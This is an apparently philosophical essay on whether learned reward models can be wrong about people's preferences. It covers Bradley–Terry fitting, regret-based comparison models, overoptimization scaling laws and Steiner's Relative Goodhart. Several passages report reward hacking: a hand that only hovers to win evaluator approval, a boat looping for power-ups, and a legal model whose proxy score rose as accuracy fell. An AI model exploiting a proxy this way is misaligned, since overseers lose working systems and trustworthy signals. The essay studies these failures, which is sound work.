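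### Fitting scores to comparisons

A typical reward model is a language model that engineers have altered to output a single number, the score r, for each response to a prompt. They run it on pairs of responses that people have compared, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that a person picks one response over the other.

The training loss for one comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability, computed from the scores, that the person would pick the response they picked. If that response scored 2 points higher than the other, P is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scored 2 points lower, P is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Engineers adjust the model in small steps to reduce the average loss. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that minimizing the average loss is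 the same as looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

The loss measures the same quantity as the canteen worker's bits, but in a different unit. A coin toss is 1 bit, or 0.69 on the loss's scale. So training improves the model on only one of the interpreter's standards, predictive fit.

With only two dishes we can find the best scores by hand. Mara takes fruit at 68 lunches in 100, so the total loss is

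−68 × ln P − 32 × ln(1 − P)

which is smallest when P is 0.68. That gives fruit its lead of ln(68/32), or 0.75. A real reward model also has to score responses that nobody has ever compared, and it does so with the same weights that engineers adjusted to fit the recorded comparisons.

### The worry, and four gaps

The worry is that if training goes well, a reward model can't be wrong about Mara's preferences, because her preferences are whatever best fits her choices and the model is whatever score best fits those same choices.

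The argument would work if "best fits her choices" meant the same thing both times. It doesn't, because there are four gaps between a fitted reward model and the best interpretation:

- Evidence: engineers fit the model to a small part of what a person does and says. The best interpretation has to account for all of it, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.
- Choice model: the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people pick the higher-scoring option apart from random slips. Real people also have habits, false beliefs and limited attention.
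- Extrapolation: engineers use the model to score responses unlike any that people compared.
- Standard: the training loss measures fit alone, while an interpreter also considers simplicity, stability, charity and what the person says about herself.

The worry is correct only if all four gaps close. The reward model would then be the best interpretation, and an interpretationist could agree that it had Mara's preferences right. As long as any gap is open, the model can differ from the best interpretation, and it is wrong about her wherever it does.

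The worry would hold under a strict form of revealed preference, on which preferences only summarize the recorded comparisons. But people would then have no preferences about options they hadn't compared, and those are the options engineers most want to use the model for.

### Three scores for one customer

Suppose the engineers recorded only the 50 lunches at which cake came first. Mara took fruit at 20 of them, so the best-fitting lead for fruit is ln(20/30), or −0.41, and the model ranks cake above fruit. No other score fits those lunches better, and the model will keep predicting her choices correctly as long as the canteen puts cake first. But on the interpretation that Mara prefers fruit and tends to take the nearest dish, the model has her preference backwards.

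Pooling all 100 lunches gives a fitted lead of 0.75, which has the right sign only because the canteen put each dish first equally often. If cake had come first at 900 of 1,000 lunches, Mara would have taken fruit at about 456 of the 1,000, and the fitted lead would be −0.18. More lunches in the same proportions wouldn't correct this.

To separate the two influences, the engineers can add a term s for the pull of the first dish. With f for the lead of fruit, the record gives two equations:

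f + s = ln(48/2) = 3.18 when fruit comes first

f − s = ln(20/30) = −0.41 when cake comes first

Adding them and halving the result gives f = 1.39, or ln 4. This is the log of the 4 to 1 odds in the interpretation that separates her taste from the effect of the counter. The pull s is 1.79, or ln 6.

| Lunches used | Placement | Lead of fruit over cake | Chance of fruit if neither dish is first |
|---|---|---|---|
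| 50 with cake first | Ignored | −0.41 | 40% |
| All 100 | Ignored | 0.75 | 68% |
| All 100 | Separate term | 1.39 | 80% |

A reward model can get the sign right and still lead to the wrong choice. Suppose an assistant fetches Mara's lunch and loses 1 point if it has to queue for fruit. An assistant using the pooled score will bring her cake, since 0.75 is less than 1, while one using the separated score will queue for the fruit.

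The lunch record still gives the separated model no evidence of how Mara would rank soup, which the canteen has never served. The loss also doesn't establish that 1.39 is the right figure, because it is exactly the same on the rival reading, on which she wants whatever the position favors. The two readings tie because the loss is calculated without considering charity or Mara's own statement.

### What people are judging when they compare

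Engineers often ask people to compare stretches of behavior, such as two short clips of a simulated car, instead of single responses. They then have to assume something about which feature of a clip people respond to. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with more reward in it, adding up the reward at each step. Knox and colleagues propose that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one that departs less from the best available course of action. For a clip without random events:

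regret = value of the starting position − (reward during the clip + value of the final position)

The value of a position is the total reward available from there by acting as well as possible. Suppose each step costs 1 point until the car reaches its goal, and both clips start five steps away. In one clip the car drives two steps toward the goal, and in the other it drives two steps away:

| | Toward the goal | Away from the goal |
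|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | −5 | −5 |
| Reward during the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Value at the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

Both clips have the same summed reward, so on the usual assumption people should pick each half the time. On the regret assumption, they should pick the first clip 98% of the time. If people mostly pick the first clip, a program that assumes summed reward can fit these choices only by giving extra reward to the squares nearer the goal. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this kind of error, in which engineers fit scores to judgments of how good each move was and then treat those scores as reward.

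The usual assumption can fail even with unlimited comparisons. If we add 2 points to every step, so that each step earns 1 point instead of costing 1, clips of equal length keep the same difference in total reward. Every comparison therefore fits both versions equally well. But a car that maximizes the first reward drives to the goal, and one that maximizes the second avoids the goal forever. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on regret don't have this problem, and that enough of them always determine which behavior is best. (Inverse reinforcement learning is similarly sensitive to a wrong model of behavior.)

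To see which assumption fits people better, the researchers taught volunteers a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The game paid $50 for reaching a destination, took away $50 for hitting a sheep, and charged a small amount for most moves. On comparisons not used for fitting, the summed-reward model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. Both models led to nearly perfect driving with samples of about 180 comparisons or more, but with samples of about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had also collected extra comparisons solely to improve the summed-reward model, and without them it did worse than driving at random.

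The researchers had told the volunteers what everything in the game was worth, so they could say which fitted reward was closer to the truth. They also discarded the data of anyone who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep, reasoning that such a person had misunderstood the game or wasn't paying attention. This was a reasonable use of charity, and they had to apply it by hand because it couldn't be done through the training loss.

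The regret model also has a weakness, because it assumes that people can recognize good moves. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports that the most common way of training language models on comparisons is consistent with both the regret and summed-reward assumptions. The 2025 paper also notes that many engineers still use summed reward because it is simpler.

### What people believe they are judging

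People can also be mistaken about what they are comparing. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from their angle it seemed to be holding it. A reward model trained as if their feedback were about what the hand actually did will reward hovering in front of the ball.

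Lang and Forré propose crediting the feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. They describe an evaluator's belief as a list of features, each with a strength, and assume that the feedback adds up the value of each feature multiplied by its strength. In an invented case, let g be the value of grasping the ball and h the value of hovering in front of it. An evaluator watching from the side believes "grasping" to degree 0.8 and "hovering" to degree 0.2, and gives the clip a score of 0.8:

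0.8g + 0.2h = 0.8

This equation allows g = 1 and h = 0, but also g = 0.5 and h = 2, on which hovering is better than grasping. A second clip, filmed from above, leaves her believing "grasping" to degree 0.1 and "hovering" to degree 0.9, and she gives it 0.1:

0.1g + 0.9h = 0.1

Only g = 1 and h = 0 satisfy both equations. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about everything she observes vary enough that together they cover every mixture of features that could really occur. If every camera had filmed from the side, further clips would have repeated the first equation.

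The proposal corrects an error, but it requires the engineers to know what the evaluator believes before they can learn what she wants. Davidson and Lewis started with the same problem, and here the engineers have to work out her beliefs by other means. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They show that a rougher model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the exact one can, and they suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave it to others to try this.

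A further proposal, from *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), is to explain people's mistakes by assuming that they make sensible use of limited time and attention. Reaching for the nearest dish saves Mara some effort when little is at stake, so on this assumption a dish's position should influence her less when a mistake would be more serious. If she developed an allergy to something in the cake, she would presumably start looking at both dishes. The assumption is like a forgiving form of charity, since it makes sense of her mistakes as well as her successes. It also gives more weight to choices she has thought about for longer, whereas the standard loss counts every comparison equally.

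### A gold model in place of a person

Most measurements of how reward models fail replace the person with another model. The best-known early experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers fitted smaller proxy models to 90,000 of these labels and held back the rest for testing. They then optimized a chatbot's responses against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

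One way to optimize is to generate n responses and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves a chatbot from its original behavior by a quantity called the KL divergence, which for this method is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Keeping the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of about 5.9. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score followed the formula

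R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain rises at first, peaks when d is α/(2β), and then falls. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the peak comes at a d of 2.5, or roughly the best of 1,400 responses. Searching through more responses would still raise the proxy score, but the chosen response would be worse by the gold standard. Larger proxies and more labels delayed the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

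Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the range of the training data. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a tiny model that can be calculated exactly. When the proxy's largest errors are on bad outputs that are initially rare, optimization raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67 before it drops to 0.40. When the largest error is on an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start. So an early improvement doesn't show that a proxy is safe to optimize further.

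Some engineers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds a similar pattern with this method, using GPT-4's verdicts on the chatbot's responses in place of a gold score. Correcting for response length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much additional comparisons help. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, with between 0.6 and 4 billion, learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

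√min(log M, K)

Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies M by 500 but raises the square root of log M by only about 40%. The formula comes from a theory in which training is like picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. The best of 1,000 draws is usually only a little better than the best of 100, and people's comparisons can only help find good responses among those they give information about. So engineers should allow more optimization only as the logarithm of the amount of data grows.

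In one version of the experiment, Aouad and colleagues generated the labels with the Bradley–Terry formula, so the choice model was exactly right. A third of the labels then differed from the gold ranking purely by chance, and the peak gain still grew at about the same slow rate. Using the correct choice model therefore didn't remove the limits of a finite sample.

### What the gold model can stand for

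Interpretationists can accept these experiments even though the gold score plays the part of something they deny, a true goal V that already has a value for every outcome. The gold score needn't represent anything hidden. It is a complete account of how the labeler would judge every response, and the proxy is trained on a sample of those judgments. The experiments show that a model can fit the sample well and still be badly wrong about the rest. A learned reward model can be wrong about a person's preferences in the same way, because those preferences depend on everything she would do and say, and engineers only ever collect a sample of it.

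The gold model is a poor stand-in for a person in other ways. It scores every response with the same fixed function, so its judgments are inconsistent only when researchers add noise. It has no false beliefs separate from its score, since any errors about the responses are already part of that score. Nobody can ask it to explain a judgment or whether it would stand by that judgment on reflection. The best interpretation of Mara must weigh her inconsistencies, false beliefs, explanations and reflective judgments. The gold model needs no such interpretation because researchers stipulate that its score is correct.

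The gold model in the 2022 experiment was also a reward model of the kind that engineers fit to human comparisons, so all four gaps lie between it and the people it replaced. Gao and colleagues state that the main limitation of their work is that their setup measures the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people intended. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann's work as an example of the philosophical difficulties with the second mismatch. The proxy's error in these experiments therefore comes only from limited data and extrapolation, and a reward model's total error about a real person could be larger.

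In some tasks, answers can be checked against a standard other than a labeler's scores. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose proxy reward rose during training while the share of questions it answered correctly fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers changed from right to wrong on 141 of 320 test questions and from wrong to right on 4. They also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. We can tell that the proxy was wrong without a detailed interpretation of anyone, because people who ask legal questions want correct answers. Most of what people want from a chatbot is harder to check.

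### When the comparisons don't decide

Two reward models can also differ because of their pretraining, which has nothing to do with the people who made the comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on two families of language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

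Two of the models came from the same developer, who trained them on the same comparisons. The one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across all ten models, the Llama models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma models did, and words about relationships lower. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers in the Gemma models included five about relationships and none about achievement, while those in the Llama models included 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement.

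Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the original language models, before anyone had trained them on human comparisons. They then trained their own reward models, using identical comparisons and settings for both families, and the difference reappeared. It was surprisingly durable when they varied the source and amount of data.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related bias. A reward model tends to give higher scores than other reward models do to text written by the language model it was built on. The comparisons used in training also affect this tendency, but it remains when researchers control for them.

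One-word answers to grand questions are unlike most of the responses people compare, so the training data may hardly bear on them. An interpreter who wanted to know whether the raters valued love above freedom would look at how they live, ask them, and prefer a reading that made sense of the answers. In the reward models, the choice of Gemma or Llama settled the matter. It can't be evidence about the raters, because they would have made the same comparisons whichever one the developer had used. If the raters do prefer one of the two, at least one of the models is wrong about them, although both may have a low training loss. (If the evidence leaves the two answers tied, it is harder to say what an error would be.)

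### Judgments made in a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the whole discussion, arguing that the comparisons developers collect usually aren't the raters' preferences. Developers ask questions like "How well do these responses follow the provided instructions?", and raters answer by applying a standard such as helpfulness, harmlessness or truthfulness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments and conclude that developers misdescribe their own methods when they claim to align AI with human preferences or to recover a reward function from someone's head.

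Suppose the canteen hires Mara to judge which dishes better meet its rules for healthy menus. She picks fruit over cake in 49 comparisons out of 50. The Bradley–Terry formula gives fruit a lead of ln 49, or 3.89, much more than the 1.39 from her own lunches. The result would be the same if she hated fruit but still did her job, because the formula has no term for the question she was asked.

The answer to the objection depends on how engineers use the fitted score. If they use it to choose Mara's lunch, it is a bad model of her preferences, and interpretationism explains why. On the best interpretation, she gave those ratings because she wants to do her job properly and believes that the rules favor fruit, but she chooses her own lunches by taste. Treating the ratings as evidence of her tastes oversimplifies how she chose. The objection therefore gives another reason to think that reward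 models can be wrong about people's preferences, and this kind of error is especially common if developers collect most of their comparisons from raters who are following rules.

If engineers use the score to check menus, however, the model should be judged against the rules, not Mara's preferences. It can still be wrong about those rules. Mara might mistakenly believe that dried fruit is low in sugar, and a model fitted to her ratings would repeat her mistake. Engineers would again have fitted it to a limited sample, with a crude account of how she judges, and would use it on dishes she never saw. So most of the argument carries over, but interpreting Mara is now only a means of finding out what the rules require. In practice the two uses are hard to separate, because a rater asked for the "better" response probably draws on both the instructions and her own tastes.

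Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should accept the second description and align AI systems with standards suited to their roles, negotiated by the people affected. They don't reject reward models for narrow tasks such as grocery shopping, where people generally know how they want to trade quality against cost, so a single score can represent their judgment well. They expect problems when developers apply such a score outside the context in which people gave their judgments. In their example, most users might say they would personally enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. A developer who treats those answers as judgments about what the chatbot should do, all things considered, ignores the copyright holders' claims.

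Developers also usually combine the comparisons of many raters. If half the raters strongly prefer brief answers and the other half strongly prefer detailed ones, the best-fitting single reward model gives both kinds of answer the same score, as if the raters were indifferent. An interpretationist would interpret each rater separately and find that none of them is indifferent, so the model is wrong about every one of them. The equal scores might still be a fair compromise, but judging that requires deciding how to weigh people's preferences against each other, which is a separate question from what they prefer.

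One part of the critique applies even to a single rater judging for herself. A reward model gives each option a numerical score, so it ranks any two options or makes them exactly equal, but people may do neither. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one with material security and no political freedom. Li (2026) reports in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that about half of the participants in one pair of experiments made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference. If the best interpretation of someone leaves two options unranked, a reward model that scores one of them 2 points higher is wrong about her, however well it fits her other choices. Developers can discard the evidence of such cases before training. In the delivery game, volunteers could answer "can't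 tell" when they compared two clips, and Knox and colleagues left those answers out of the data.

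## What does Goodhart's law mean if several interpretations are equally good?

A reward model is wrong about Mara wherever it differs from the best interpretation of her. If two interpretations tie for best but disagree about whether fruit or cake would be better for her, any score the model gives will agree with one and differ from the other. Goodhart's law has the same problem, because it is usually stated as a comparison between a proxy and one true goal. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five essays, Charlie Steiner tries to restate the law without assuming a single true goal. He means "reducing" in two senses. He wants AI systems to show less of the problem the law describes, and he wants to explain the law in terms of physical facts about people and the ways we model them.

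### Absolute and Relative Goodhart

Steiner calls the usual version Absolute Goodhart. It assumes that a person has True Values, V, that score every possible state of the world, and that strongly optimizing a proxy, U, tends to lead to states where U is high and V is low. *Take Goodhart Seriously* is a recent example of this view. It treats the objective engineers write down as a proxy for the developer's true intent, adds that training can introduce a further discrepancy, and concludes that nobody can robustly build the intended goal into an AI system. Every attempt to learn human values looks doomed on this view, because anything an AI learns about V is also a proxy, however sophisticated.

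Steiner denies that people have True Values (V). Anyone who infers values from a human body has to decide which atoms belong to the person, what to do when the person gives different answers at different times, and how to extend those answers to new situations. Different decisions lead to different values. His version of Goodhart's law, Relative Goodhart, therefore replaces the proxy with one model of a person's values, and the True Values with other reasonable models, especially those that come to mind when people talk about what someone wants.

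One commenter objected that these points show that a person's values are hard to find, but don't rule out a single set of beliefs and desires that describes the person well. Steiner replied that he was mostly attacking the assumption that people have a utility function we can check an AI's results against. He agreed that he needed to state his claim more clearly.

The objection is right about the list of decisions, since a question can be hard and still have an answer. The conclusion that there is no answer also depends on the interpretationist's premise that only the standards of interpretation could settle the matter, and on the arguments that those standards can leave a tie. A mentalist who rejects that premise can still use Relative Goodhart, but only as advice for people who don't yet know V.

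### The four types restated

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can go wrong. Each has an absolute and a relative form:

| Type | Absolute Goodhart | Relative Goodhart |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest proxy score also selects for errors in the proxy, so the true value is usually lower | Picking what one model rates highest also selects for that model's peculiarities, so other models usually rate it lower |
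| Extremal | Very high proxy scores occur in unusual situations, where the proxy may no longer track the goal | Very high scores on one model occur in unusual situations, where other models may no longer agree with it |
| Causal | Proxy and goal rise together, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal | Two models usually favor the same outcomes, but some actions raise only one of the scores |
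| Adversarial | People with other aims learn to score well on the proxy, which breaks its link with the goal | People with other aims learn to score well on one model, and other models rate the result badly |

The arithmetic of the regressional type doesn't require a true goal. Suppose two models' ratings of possible lunches follow the same bell curve around zero and have a correlation of 0.5. Lunches that the first model rates at 4 then get an average of 2 from the second, the same drop as when a proxy equals the true value plus an equally variable error. But here, lunches that the second model rates at 4 also get an average of 2 from the first. Neither model has to be in error, unlike the proxy in the absolute version.

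Steiner gives an example that fits the extremal type. He likes dancing and he likes the taste of sugar. A planner that followed only his preference for sugar would keep him at home eating it all day, which is not what he wants. The two preferences also belong to different descriptions of his life, since dancing is one of the activities that make up a day and the taste of sugar is a momentary sensation.

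For the causal type, suppose Mara walks to the market every Saturday to buy fruit. A model on which she wants fruit and one on which she wants to stay healthy both score those Saturdays highly. An assistant that has twice as much fruit delivered to her door raises the first score, but may lower the second because she no longer walks to the market. For the adversarial type, suppose a supplier discovers that the assistant looks for the word "fruit" on the label and starts selling fruit-flavored sweets. Nearly every other reasonable model of Mara rates the sweets below an apple.

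### The dolphins and the clean pool

Dolphin trainers once gave their dolphins a fish for each piece of trash they removed from the pool. The dolphins learned to hoard trash and rip it up so they could deliver many small pieces. We can see what went wrong without knowing everything the trainers valued. A simple model needs to include only the amount of trash in the pool, whether a dolphin delivers a piece, and whether it gets a fish.

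We predict the trainers' behavior far better if we suppose they want a clean pool than if we suppose they want one full of scraps. Their preference for a clean pool is therefore competent in Steiner's sense, and he calls it one-sided because the evidence overwhelmingly favors it over the opposite. The reward scheme failed because its outcome violated this preference.

The scheme itself is some evidence against this reading, since the trainers rewarded small pieces. Steiner discusses the same problem in the boat-racing game Coast Runners. OpenAI trained a program to play it, using the game's score as the reward, and the program learned to drive in a circle collecting three power-ups, crashing and catching fire without finishing the race. The programmers' choice of reward suggests that they cared about the score, but the best overall interpretation is that they wanted the boat to win and misjudged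 what the program would do. To reach this conclusion, an interpreter has to allow that people make mistakes.

In many familiar examples of Goodhart's law, people can picture what they want but are wrong about what optimizing the proxy will produce. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner accepts that we can handle these easy cases by pretending that people have True Values.

Harder cases arise when people can't judge an AI's output competently. Suppose an AI optimizes a plan for a party until similar people disagree about whether it is good, and each person's verdict depends on how the question is worded. Nobody has a competent preference against the plan, but we may still suspect that something has gone wrong.

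### When interpretations agree and when they split

The dolphin case suggests a general rule. A proxy that favors an outcome is definitely wrong if that outcome is worse than some other available outcome on every admissible interpretation. If the outcome is worse on some admissible interpretations and better on others, the proxy is neither right nor wrong. Only admissible interpretations have to agree. We could invent an interpretation on which the trainers love scraps, but it isn't admissible because other interpretations are better.

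Some philosophers use a similar method, called supervaluation, for vague words. No exact height separates tall people from everyone else, so there are many acceptable places to draw the line. A man of 2.1 meters is tall wherever we draw it, so he is definitely tall. A man of 1.8 meters is tall under some choices but not others, so "he is tall" is neither true nor false. But "either he is tall or he isn't" is still true, because it holds wherever we draw the line. Lewis's cautious policy for tied schemes of interpretation works like this, crediting Karl only with the attitudes that all the tied schemes assign.

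Suppose the two readings of Mara's lunches are equally good. Under both readings, she wants fruit when fruit comes first, so a reward model that ranks cake higher at those lunches is definitely wrong. When cake comes first, the readings differ, so the model can rank either dish higher without being definitely wrong.

A model can also combine acceptable judgments in an unacceptable way. If Mara prefers fruit and the counter distracts her, taking the cake placed first is a mistake, and moving the fruit forward helps her avoid it. If she wants whatever the position favors, taking the cake is not a mistake, and moving the fruit changes what she wants. An assistant might treat taking the cake as a mistake but refuse to move the fruit because that would change what she wants. Each judgment fits one of the readings, but no admissible reading supports both, so the assistant is definitely wrong about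 her.

A well-known weakness of supervaluation is that it is itself vague which ways of drawing the line between tall and not tall are acceptable, so it is also vague who is definitely tall. The same problem arises for interpretations of Mara, because which ones are admissible depends on how we measure simplicity and what we count as an agent. Steiner grants that some of this freedom remains and compares it to the choice of a programming language in theories of simplicity.

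Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested that Steiner could make nearly all his points without mentioning models, by saying that people have many preferences, which conflict more often in unfamiliar situations. In the trolley problem, where someone can save several people by killing one, Byrnes's dislike of killing conflicts with his wish to save lives. Steiner accepted this phrasing but didn't want to use only that one. He thinks of about 10,000 overlapping models of a person, most of which don't resemble little agents with wishes. He wouldn't settle the trolley problem by letting each preference control the lever part of the time.

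Byrnes's version works for conflicts between things a person definitely wants. It works less well for Mara, because the two readings of her behavior differ on whether the pull of the first dish is one of her preferences at all. If we say she prefers both fruit and the first dish, we have already rejected the reading on which the counter distracts her.

### How much of a true goal the law needs

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth studies how little we need to assume about true value to show that a proxy fails. Neth starts from an earlier theorem about a world with limited resources and many features, such as happiness and beauty. Fully maximizing a proxy that counts only some of the features drives all the others to their lowest possible level. If any resources still went to an uncounted feature, moving them to a counted one would raise the proxy's score.

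The theorem doesn't show that this is bad, because the uncounted features might not matter. Neth therefore adds a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some uncounted feature is now above its minimum and that every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing would have. The condition uses only a ranking of states from better to worse, and some pairs of states can be left unranked. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that in every best state some uncounted feature is above its minimum. Under that condition, maximizing the proxy doesn't lead to a best state.

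In Neth's example, x is the amount of happiness and y the amount of beauty. Neither can fall below 0, and limited resources require that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

If we start with 3 units each of happiness and beauty and maximize happiness alone, we end with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If true value is the sum of the two, it falls from 6 to 4.25. But if we start with 2 units of each, it rises from 4 to 4.25. Maximizing a proxy that ignores half of what matters can therefore improve on a bad starting point.

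Neth supposes that there is one correct way to trade happiness against beauty. If there are several admissible interpretations, we can apply the test to each of them:

| Interpretation | Value at the start (3, 3) | Value after maximizing happiness (4.25, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness and beauty count equally | 6 | 4.25 |
| Beauty counts double | 9 | 4.25 |
| Happiness counts triple | 12 | 12.75 |

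If only the first two interpretations are admissible, the proxy has definitely failed. If the third is also admissible, there is no definite answer. The outcome is definitely worse if, on every admissible interpretation, a unit of happiness is worth less than about 2.4 units of beauty. So we can give up V and keep the mathematics of Goodhart's law, because each result can hold on every admissible interpretation.

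This helps with a second objection from the commenter who thought Steiner had shown only that values are hard to find. The commenter described Goodhart's law as an impossibility result. An impossibility proof is stronger if it holds even under favorable assumptions. On this view, the existence of true values is a favorable assumption, so the task becomes even harder without them, or at least different. Steiner thinks that giving up True Values makes the task more manageable. He says in *Goodhart: Endgame* that we no longer have to hit a vanishingly small target and can aim for a "fuzzy blob" of values that people could reasonably ascribe to us.

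Both can be right, because they measure success differently. Each additional admissible interpretation makes an AI's task harder if it has to choose something they all count as an improvement, but easier if it only has to avoid what they all count as worse. Steiner's fuzzy blob is closer to the second standard, which is a low one for a very powerful AI.

Steiner also claims that nothing in Relative Goodhart is unknowable, since we compare the models we have with one another. That is true of the models, but no one can be sure that they include all the admissible interpretations, which depend on everything a person does and would do. Ten models fitted to the same 100 lunches may agree with one another and all be wrong about Mara. Neth similarly argues that when engineers optimize several proxies at once, the whole set can still leave out something that matters if nobody can measure it.

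### Where the models stop agreeing

Steiner thinks that models of a person's preferences have a domain of validity, the range of situations in which the reasonable models roughly agree. Newton's mechanics is similarly limited, since it works well for a thrown ball and badly for anything moving close to the speed of light. Two models can predict exactly the same behavior everywhere and still disagree about what the person wants in some situations. Those situations are outside the domain that matters for Goodhart's law, even though the person's behavior in them is predictable.

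Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that simplicity can't separate wants from mistakes, describes Goodhart's law as model splintering for values. Model splintering is a related problem in which an idea that makes sense in one model of the world becomes ambiguous in a more detailed one. For example, a simple theory of gases treats all gases alike, but in a more detailed theory, "a liter of gas" could be nitrogen or oxygen, which behave differently. Similarly, people who once valued honor may now have several more specific ideas instead, and it isn't clear which of these they should value.

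He recommends studying how one imperfect model replaces another, without first defining a perfect one. *Learning values, or defining them?* gives similar advice about a procedure P that is supposed to discover a person's true reward R. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of R, so it is more useful to ask whether P is a good definition of human values than whether it will converge on R.

Armstrong also separates two situations that look alike to a machine. In the first, people can see that the machine has got a concept wrong, as when a robot whose task is to put one toy brick on top of another merely flips the brick over. Under the general rule this is definitely wrong, and the robot needs more feedback. In the second, people themselves no longer know how the concept applies, so the interpretations conflict. More feedback won't be enough then, and someone has to resolve the ambiguity.

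Steiner advises keeping the world inside the domain of validity where possible. He thinks the whole idea of human preferences breaks down in the strange situations where models of people's preferences disagree, and he doesn't believe that a wonderful future is hidden there. A reply to *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* compares this caution to ordinary scientific practice, in which researchers don't trust a model outside the range where experiments support it.

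A method called the quantilizer puts some of this caution into practice. It starts with a range of ordinary actions that people consider safe and picks at random from those that score above a cutoff, such as the top 1%. It doesn't look for the single highest score, so it is less likely to find an action that exploits an error. Steiner points out that choosing from the top 1% of ordinary actions is weak optimization and won't solve problems that people find hard.

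A reader of *Goodhart: Endgame* raised a more basic difficulty. The future differs from the past, especially if AI systems invent new technologies, so sometimes every available option will be unfamiliar. The advice to stay inside the domain of validity is then no help, except perhaps as a reason to prefer the options on which the models differ least.

### Ten models and a strange meal

An AI can also leave the domain of validity because of the way it combines models. In Steiner's example, someone has ten models of their own taste in food and is looking for the best possible meal. Nine of the models rate a strange meal at 2 out of 10, and the last rates it at 1,000. The mean is 101.8 and the median is 2. Suppose there are also a familiar meal that every model rates at 7 and a spicy one that nine models rate at 9 and the last at 1. Several rules for combining the ratings are possible:

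| Rule | Familiar meal | Strange meal | Spicy meal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 101.8 | 8.2 | Strange |
| Median | 7 | 2 | 9 | Spicy |
| Lowest rating | 7 | 2 | 1 | Familiar |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 7 | −197.6 | 5.8 | Familiar |

Steiner favors rules that give more weight to pessimistic models or penalize disagreement between models. He says he doesn't want an outcome to score extremely high under one way of modeling him while other reasonable ways give it no clear score.

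According to Steiner, this caution would make no sense if exactly one of the models were true and we didn't know which. We would then have a one-in-ten chance of a meal worth 1,000, and averaging would be the right response. But if all ten models are acceptable descriptions of the same person, there is no such chance. The 1,000 is just the result of applying one description where it diverges from the others.

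He is right that averaging loses its usual justification when there is no fact to be uncertain about. But he goes too far in saying that uncertainty about a fact would leave no room for caution. Suppose an assistant knows from experience that meals are worth 5 to Mara on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and treats the ten ratings as noisy measurements of what a new meal is worth. If all the errors follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives the estimate

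5 + (average rating − 5) × 2² / (2² + error²)

where "error" is the likely error in the average rating. If it is 1 for the familiar meal, the estimate is 6.6. The ratings of the strange meal vary so much that the likely error in their average is about 100, which brings the estimate down to 5.04. So the assistant chooses the familiar meal, although it believes that each meal has exactly one true value. This relies on the assumption that meals worth 1,000 are practically unheard of, which seems fair for lunch.

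Steiner himself makes much the same point in reply to a reader. Different curves fitted to the same data tend to agree near the data and diverge farther away, so someone who corrects for the highest estimate's tendency to be too high will stay close to the data.

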